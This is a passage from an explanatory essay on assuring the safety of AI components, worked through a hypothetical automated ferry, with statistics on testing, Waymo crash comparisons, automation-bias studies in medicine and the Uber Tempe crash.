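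To evaluate INSYTE, two co-authors who hadn't written its levels tried it on familiar systems such as ChatGPT and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Sixteen researchers and practitioners, half of them from healthcare, then each scored a system and answered ten questions. Seven took part in the first round. Porter and colleagues then clarified the descriptions and added examples before the other nine took part in a second round.

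The share who found the process acceptably easy rose from 57% to 100%, counting "some effort" as acceptable. The groups were small and different people took part in each round, so the revisions may not explain all of the rise. Fifteen of the sixteen thought the framework could be useful in their work. The other, who worked at an AI software company, thought it would suit regulators and standards bodies better.

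Some evaluators found it hard to choose between neighbouring levels, particularly for breadth and depth, and one was unsure whether the user of a decision-support tool was part of the system. Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher level when in doubt, to avoid underestimating the risk. The questionnaire measured how easy and useful people found INSYTE, but it can't show whether two assessors would give the same ferry the same scores. That consistency would matter a great deal if the scores decided how much evidence the ferry's builder had to supply.

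### Four dimensions for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe systems by a profile, but with four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Their levels adapt the SAE scale.
- **Efficacy** combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is.
- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit.
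- **Generality** is the range of tasks and domains in which the agent can work.

For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between simulated, physical and "mediated" environments. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people. An agent with a limited set of actions scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one. When the ferry's component only makes recommendations to the officer, its environment is mediated. Connecting the component to the steering makes the environment physical. If its actions count as limited, this raises its efficacy from 2 to 3 with no change to the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these values as rough heuristics and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might need to be added.

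A single autonomy score leaves out differences in efficacy and generality, as their examples show. They give a 3 for autonomy both to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it has access to tools. But AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game, while the language model gets 3 because it can operate a computer. A Waymo robotaxi gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but 2 for generality because it only drives.

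Porter and colleagues criticise this scheme for merging intervention with oversight, leaving adaptiveness out of its levels and ignoring the complexity of the physical environment. A robot in an empty warehouse could therefore have the same efficacy as one in a crowded street. However, none of INSYTE's eight dimensions measures how much harm a system could do, so the ferry's scores could stay the same if it carried explosives instead of passengers.

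Another problem, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is that most evaluations of agents' autonomy, including those based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark score, like the ferry model's test report, doesn't depend on how the component is connected.

### One number or a profile

A single level is easy to remember and to write into law. Some US states have used the SAE levels in legislation. A regulator can set a requirement for every vehicle "at level 3 or above", which would be hard to do with a radar chart. Porter and colleagues accept that scales like the SAE levels have also helped people compare systems and plan their development.

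The numbered levels of automation are less precise than they look. During debates on what became Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, the responsible minister said that the SAE levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards". Carmakers use labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because they are unsure where level 3 begins. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. For example, a level 3 car relies on a person as its fallback, while a level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not.

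Porter and colleagues also warn that people may take a low level of autonomy to mean low risk. In their worked example of components for automated driving, an emergency brake scores 3 for independence from intervention and 2 for both the diversity and the dynamism of its environment. A component that negotiates road junctions scores 1 for independence from intervention and 0 for independence from oversight, but 5 for both diversity and dynamism. Its developers also left more of its behaviour to learning, so it scores 3 for underspecification, compared with 1 for the brake.

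The junction component scores low on independence because its job is difficult and it can't yet cope reliably without frequent human help. The person who is supposed to provide that help has to follow a scene in which pedestrians step out and signals change within seconds. Ranking the two components by independence alone would therefore be misleading, because the junction component would look like the safer one.

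A defender of single scales could reasonably argue that the level was never meant to measure risk, and that an assessor should consider the environment separately. But doing so adds another dimension to the assessment, and adding the factors that matter for safety turns the single scale into a profile.

Profiles have the opposite weakness of distinguishing too many cases to write a rule for each. Eight dimensions with six levels each give 6⁸, or 1,679,616, possible combinations. A regulator has to group them, which again means deciding which differences matter most. INSYTE's dimensions are deliberately unranked. Porter and colleagues suggest that someone could calculate an overall risk score from a profile, but they give no formula.

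Adding the levels doesn't work, because they only give an order, and a step from 1 to 2 on breadth has no fixed value in steps on oversight. For example, the ferry that changes course on its own has a total of 25, the same as another component in the York example, which overtakes on motorways but may only operate under active human supervision.

For assurance, the profile is still the better starting point, because it makes the assessor examine the junction as well as the driver. A single level works well enough as a label once somebody has done that analysis, but it shouldn't determine how much evidence a builder has to provide.

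### From a profile to a requirement

The eight scores need careful reading because Porter and colleagues define the environment as what the system can detect. A ferry with poor cameras could therefore get a lower score for diversity than one with good cameras in the same harbour, even though the kayaks it can't see are still there. To judge how dangerous the harbour is, an assessor should describe the harbour first and then ask which parts of it the component can detect.

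The scores also describe how the system's makers intend it to be used. A 0 for independence from oversight means that the company plans for an officer to monitor every recommendation, but it isn't evidence that she still does so after forty crossings. Porter and colleagues suggest comparing the intended profile with actual use, which would at least reveal any difference.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes one set of levels for what an agent can do and another for the autonomy an organisation allows it. An assessment of capability informs the organisation's decision about what to permit but does not determine it. For example, a ferry company might have good reasons to let a component only recommend a course, even if the component can steer across the harbour alone.

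One such reason is that some actions can't be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system's design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether the action can be reversed depends on the action itself. For example, an officer's approval doesn't make a collision reversible. INSYTE has no axis for recording reversibility.

A requirement needs quantities that a profile doesn't contain. A score of 4 for dynamism means that the traffic around the ferry changes often, but an engineer can't test a component against that score. Suppose the ferry travels at 5 metres a second and needs 20 seconds to turn clear of an obstacle. It covers 100 metres in that time, so the component has to detect a stationary kayak from more than 100 metres away. The ferry's builder can test this once somebody has also decided how often the component may fail. A ferry twice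 as fast with the same turning time could have the same eight scores, but its component would need to detect the kayak from more than 200 metres away.

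## How deciding instead of advising changes the risk and the amount of evidence

Even a component that can usually detect a kayak from more than 100 metres away will miss some of them, so the ferry company has to decide how many mistakes it can accept. The answer depends on the officer as well as the model, because a wrong decision that she notices and corrects in time does no damage. If she catches 90% of the wrong decisions, the other 10% take effect:

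uncorrected wrong decisions = number of decisions × component error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The figures for the ferry are invented. Each year it has 10,000 encounters in which another vessel comes close enough to require a decision, and the company accepts an average of at most one uncorrected wrong decision a year. Suppose the officer catches 90% of the errors when the component only recommends a course. The component can make ten errors a year, because she stops nine of them, so the limit on its error rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the ferry turns unless she vetoes it, and she catches 60% of the errors, the limit falls to 1 in 4,000. If the component steers alone, nobody catches its errors and the limit is 1 in 10,000.

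A builder who wants to remove the officer therefore has to show an error rate ten times lower for the same model in the same harbour. A model that errs once in 2,000 encounters would be good enough to recommend a course, with one uncorrected error every two years. If it steered alone, it would make five uncorrected errors a year.

The result is very sensitive to the catch rate when that rate is high. An officer who catches 80% of errors instead of 90% lets through twice as many. The formula doesn't apply to the display, where the component makes no decisions and only the officer's should be counted.

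### From an error rate to a number of trials

The builder now has a target for each arrangement and needs evidence that the component meets it. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3 (ln 20 ≈ 2.996).

According to the statistical rule of three, if a component completes 3/p independent, representative trials without an error, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below p. The 95% means that a component with an error rate of p or worse would complete all those trials without an error at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular component has a 95% probability of having an error rate below p, which would also depend on what the tester knew about it beforehand.

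| Arrangement | Assumed catch rate | Tolerable error rate | Encounters without an error | Time at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a course | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| Changes course unless vetoed | 60% | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | About 14 months |
| Changes course alone | None | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years |

The times in the last column would be the same in a busier harbour. Twice as many encounters would halve the tolerable error rate and double the number of trials needed, but the trials would also arrive twice as fast. The times depend on how many uncorrected errors the company accepts per year. If it accepted one every ten years, the time in the last row would be 30 years with a single ferry.

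A component that only just meets its target will probably fail this test. With a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 285,000. One error during the trial doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of encounters needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or roughly 47,000 for the ferry that steers alone.

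### When the trials count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble actual service. Suppose 1% of the ferry's encounters happen in fog, where the component errs 5% of the time, and the builder runs the trial only in clear weather. The component could complete all 30,000 trial encounters without an error and still make about five errors a year in fog.

The trials also have to be independent, and encounters on the same day usually aren't, because they share light, tide and traffic. With 100 encounters a day and a correlation of 0.1 between them, survey statisticians would roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which is 10.9. The builder's 30,000 encounters are then worth about 2,750 independent ones, which isn't quite enough even for the ferry that only recommends a course.

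*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the dependence between runs as unknown. Its model has one probability that a run fails and another that a run fails when the previous one did. An assessor who assumes the two are equal is assuming independence, and needs a reason for it.

Updates add to the difficulty, because the evidence applies only to the version of the component that the builder tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version of the software. Dstl extends this to hardware and data, and advises retesting after every change to any of them. The builder of the self-steering ferry would have to leave the model unchanged for three years, even if engineers noticed faults they knew how to fix.

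Software engineers have models that track reliability through a series of updates. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. They found the models potentially valuable for planning tests. However, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that extrapolating the trend in takeovers is not a suitable basis for safety claims. Takeovers could become rarer because the cars improve or because test drivers grow more reluctant to intervene.

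### What the formula omits

The formula treats the catch rate as a fixed number, although it depends on how much time the officer has to respond. Suppose she needs 10 seconds to look up, find the other vessel and decide whether to veto. If the component announces each turn 15 seconds in advance, she has time to catch errors. With 5 seconds' notice she can catch hardly any, however attentive she is.

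The formula also counts every error equally, so a wrongly cancelled appointment, which a clerk can restore, counts as much as an irreversible collision. An assessor can correct for this by applying the formula to each kind of error separately and weighting each result by the harm that kind of error would cause.

Many copies of one model can fail together. Suppose a hundred ferries use the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an error on a given day. The fleet will average one error every ten days, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the rescue services will rarely face more than one or two on the same day. If a single flaw affects all hundred ferries, such as confusion over a new type of buoy, there may be no errors for years and then a hundred in one morning. An officer on shore who supervises several ferries would then have to catch errors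 on all of them at once.

Finally, a component that acts changes the situations it meets next. A builder can test the model quite safely by letting it calculate courses while the officer steers, and comparing its courses with hers. But the ship's encounters during that test follow from her steering. If the component tends to pass behind a tug where she would pass in front, it will later meet sailing boats that she would have avoided, and the recordings from the test won't contain those encounters. The builder therefore needs some trials in which the component steers, with the officer ready to take over.

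### Fewer errors than the officer, and still too many

The officer corrects the component's mistakes, but she also makes her own. Suppose that without any component she errs once in 500 encounters, or 20 times a year. A component that steers alone and errs once in 1,000 encounters would halve that to ten. Having her steer instead because a person seems safer would then cause ten more errors a year.

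Ten errors a year is still ten times what the company said it would accept. If the component recommends courses and she catches 90% of its errors, the number falls to one. The ferry with the recommending component therefore looks best on these figures, but this depends heavily on her continuing to catch errors at that rate. She may also overrule some correct courses, which the formula leaves out.

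By the rule of three, 1,500 encounters without an error would support the claim "better than the officer", while "at most one uncorrected error a year" would need 30,000. If the company's only alternative is to carry on as before, the first claim may reasonably justify letting the component steer. The company should then say openly that it has relaxed its original target, which the officer never met on her own either.

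### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis provide real data on a component that acts with nobody in the driver's seat to catch its errors. A car can still ask remote staff for information in difficult situations, so the crash record reflects the whole service, including that help, rather than the driving software alone.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts the crashes into eleven types. According to Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper in the series, on 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. These studies were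 peer-reviewed, but as TechSpot points out, they came from Waymo itself.

Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
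| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation based on the published reductions. The calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow. The last row is based on only about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. The reductions also vary a lot by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

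*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion from older data. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in almost 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% based on the counts alone. The analysis was independent, but it relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. No other company publishes enough data for such a comparison.

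In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had covered only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result.

**Counting crashes.** Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, while people don't report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

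Other judges might classify the crashes differently. Jang gave a language model written criteria for the same judgement, and it classed 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If the count of 64 rose in proportion, it would become about 79. The reduction would shrink noticeably, from 68% to 61%, but Waymo would still have a much lower rate.

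For injury crashes, Waymo instead raises the human benchmark to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo adjusts for this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, removing the adjustment lowers the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark falls from 82% to 74%.

A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied taxis raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference.

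Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably don't explain most of the improvement. Jang's result is about how severe a crash is once it has happened, so it doesn't contradict the lower crash rate.

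**The choice of benchmark.** The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low" in the headline of its report on the IIHS study. Waymo answers that comparing the taxis with the average measures their effect on the roads as they are now, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. This is a fair answer if the question is whether the taxis reduce injuries, but it doesn't establish that they drive as well as a careful person, which someone deciding how much risk to tolerate might well want to know.

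The roads and hours matter too. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities have hardly any snow. Human crash risk is higher at night. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use new mileage data to calculate benchmarks by hour and day of the week. The website's comparison doesn't yet adjust for time of day because its mileage data are annual averages.

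Apart from Austin, where IIHS had very few miles to study, the two sets of results differ most in San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo's website reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and outcomes, and Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, so neither is a general measure of how safe the cars are in that city.

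The biggest limitation of these comparisons for an assurance case is that they pool many versions of the software. They show that the service has caused fewer crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, but a new release could be worse than its predecessors. Waymo accepts that the comparison does not settle whether a release is "safe enough". It argues that each release is safe enough in a separate safety case beforehand, and uses the crash data afterwards to check its process.

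### Where testing alone runs out

Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo's total mileage is now near the top of that range, but it covers many versions of the software, and the national rate includes rural roads and freeways.

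Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016), for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the actual rate to within 20%, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

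The first of these distances, 275 million miles, seemed out of reach in 2016 but no longer does. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and at 5 million a week they would cover it in just over a year. Driving that distance with one version of the software is now the harder requirement. A large fleet also doesn't solve the ethical problem, because the public would be exposed to the risk while the company collected its evidence.

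Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, had already examined this difficulty in 1993 for software whose failure could kill, such as flight controls. For an aircraft system, the target may be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

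Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of two separately written programs to conclude that they almost never fail together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and demonstrating independence at such low rates would take as much testing as demonstrating the reliability directly.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate should, after any period without a failure, give roughly even odds that the system will survive another period of the same length. A version of this reasoning can be applied to the ferry by treating every error rate as equally likely beforehand. Even after a three-year trial with 30,000 encounters and no errors, the chance of at least one error in the next year's 10,000 encounters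 would be one in four.

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, and Zhao and colleagues propose using it cautiously, through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and assessors often choose one for mathematical convenience. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what she can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits.

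Suppose that before the ferry's trial the assessor is 90% sure that its error rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, and the remaining 10% just above the target of 1 in 10,000, where the component is too error-prone but hardest to catch out. After n encounters without an error, the odds that the component meets the target are:

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × exp(0.00009 × n)

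The two error rates differ by 0.00009. The assessor needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95% confidence and reaches them after about 8,300 encounters instead of 30,000, so the trial would take ten months instead of three years.

The reduction in encounters depends almost entirely on her being 90% sure beforehand. If she were only 50% sure, she would need about 32,700 encounters, which is more than the rule of three requires. A single error in the trial would also, in the least favourable case, remove all her prior confidence, because her statement allows for an error rate of zero, which an error disproves. To avoid this, she also has to state a lower limit on the error rate, one that the component could not plausibly beat.

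*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise finds that relatively high prior confidence could make the necessary testing of autonomous vehicles feasible. Zhao and colleagues expect a large benefit from prior confidence only if the design itself gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins. The weights of the ferry's model, unlike the relief valve's spring, give no such reasons, so the assessor would have to justify her 90% with other evidence, such as simulations or the component's record in a more difficult harbour.

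## What human review can contribute, and who answers for the decision

The ferry's targets were based on the assumption that the officer would catch 90% of errors when the component recommends a course and 60% when the ferry turns unless the officer vetoes. An assurance case needs evidence that a person will catch the errors, just as it needs evidence for any other claim.

The claim holds only if she has information the component lacks, enough time, the skill to judge and to take over, a reason to doubt the component, and the power to intervene. The table applies these conditions to the two arrangements that depend on her. The intervals between errors are calculated for a component that only just meets its target.

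| Condition | Recommends a course | Changes course unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She has the view from the window, if she looks before accepting | She has the same view but less reason to look |
| Time | The ferry holds its course until she decides, so the traffic sets the limit | The component's notice period sets the limit |
| Skill | She steers on every crossing | She steers only after a veto |
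| Reason to doubt | An error about every five weeks | An error about every five months |
| Power | The ferry turns only if she acts | She needs a veto that works and an employer who accepts late ferries |

The table overstates how much human review helps with errors of omission. If the component doesn't detect a kayak, it won't recommend or announce a turn, so the officer has nothing to reject or veto. The two arrangements are therefore almost the same for this kind of error. In both, she can only notice that the kayak is missing from the screen by watching the water as if the component weren't there.

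The skill she needs also changes. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, says operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise the symptoms of a failing AI component as they emerge. An officer can be very good at steering a ferry without being able to recognise those symptoms.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

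Automation bias is people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

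When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 45%.

Each of these last three figures is the share of wrong suggestions that still ended in a correct rating, so it is close to a catch rate. If the ferry's officer did only as well as the very experienced radiologists, the recommending component would have to err no more than once in about 5,450 encounters, instead of once in 1,000.

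The figures probably don't transfer to other settings. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI product. Diagnostic Imaging adds that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare their results with those of radiologists reading alone. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard to rate.

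AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, which is closer to the missed kayak. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also fixated less often and for less time on those images.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. After answering each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

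When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported it kept their own in 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the cases with convincing citations may also have been harder.

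The 64.6% excludes cases in which the physician was wrong at first, so it is not an overall catch rate. The published counts imply 44 decisions in which both CORA and the physician were wrong at first, and none of them ended in a correct answer. Including these, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions and physicians got 31 of them right, a catch rate of 34%.

The physicians' final answers were also wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right. In total, they made 128 errors with CORA's help, compared with 92 in CORA's own answers. The ferry formula would count only the 61 CORA errors that the physicians did not correct.

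A reviewer who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, hid the AI assistant's suggestions in some of their 260 simulated consultations. When the suggestion was wrong, the 13 family doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it, and in 38.8% if they couldn't.

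The difference could be due to chance, and one of the paper's affiliations is the company that makes the assistant. But the second figure alone suggests that the same cases are often hard for both people and models. On the ferry, low sun that hides a kayak from the camera may hide it from the officer too.

Randomized trials give better evidence of the effects of wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a group that received planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for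 the other group.

Both scores are averages over six cases, so they measure joint performance rather than how often physicians caught the errors. The physicians' top diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases when three of the six contained planted errors, and in 90.5% when none did. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, physicians were right in about 62% of the altered ones, which gives a rough estimate of the catch rate. Some of them may never have seen the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

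*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

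The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. An assessor can't put these figures into the ferry formula, because a poor joint result may come from accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. But they are a warning that a reviewer can add more errors than she catches once the component is better than she is. The company might still want her if the errors she catches would cause collisions and the ones she adds only cause unnecessary detours.

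### Losing practice, and the Tempe crash

The ferry's third arrangement has a problem that a one-hour experiment can't show. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators keep their skills by using them, so when a machine does the routine work, they lose practice and their running sense of what the process is doing. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work did. People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training.

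A component that just meets the target for the third arrangement makes 2.5 errors a year. An officer who catches 60% of them takes over for a good reason once or twice a year.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene if the driving system failed. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

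The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. The operator was looking down at a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019).

According to *Blind Spot*, about 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to swerve around what it took to be a stationary obstacle, then recognised a moving bicycle on a collision course. Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. Volvo's own emergency braking was also off while the computer drove. The system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond usefully. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers 3.6 metres in that time.

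NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Fortune reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

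The operator in Uber's car had a lit road in front of her, a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so most of the conditions for effective review were in place. But Uber had done too little to keep her attention on the road, and nothing in the car would alert her in time.

### Arrangements in which review works

Human review of AI advice can work well. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos, with and without AI advice. They followed the advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and did better with it than they or the AI did alone. The researchers think the endoscopists weighed their own reliability against the AI's in each case.

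Vaccaro and colleagues cite two tasks from another team, both using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. For the ferry, this means testing the officer's unaided judgement as well as the component.

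A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the advice has something to compare it with. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had the 53 participants who received suggestions from GPT-5 answer before seeing them. Only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 apparently include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so this figure doesn't measure how often participants rejected wrong suggestions, but harmful changes were clearly rare.

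Answering before the AI does isn't enough on its own. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

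Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial doesn't show which order catches more of them, but it does show that the AI's opinion can lose its independence too. When clinicians went first and the model saw their answers, its output included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. An officer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore choose her own course before seeing the component's, and the component shouldn't receive hers. This is practical when the ferry waits for her decision, but much less so when it turns after a short notice period.

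**Directing attention.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of a remedy for automation bias. The trial gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. The treatment group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

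This is again a joint score, and it doesn't show how many of the planted errors each group caught. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The traffic light may have helped because it used judgements from other models, whereas a confidence score often comes from the model that made the mistake.

Selective referral sends the reviewer only the doubtful cases. Suppose the ferry's component makes ten errors in 10,000 encounters, and eight of them fall among the 500 encounters in which it is least certain. If it refers only those 500 to the officer, she sees an error about once in 60 encounters instead of once in 1,000, and has much more time for each. But referral can only catch errors that the component has some sign of, so the other two take effect without review. That is already more than the one a year that the company accepts.

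A general warning that AI can be wrong may do little to stop people from following its bad advice. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. On images for which the advice was wrong, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who got advice without a warning and only 4% for people who got no advice.

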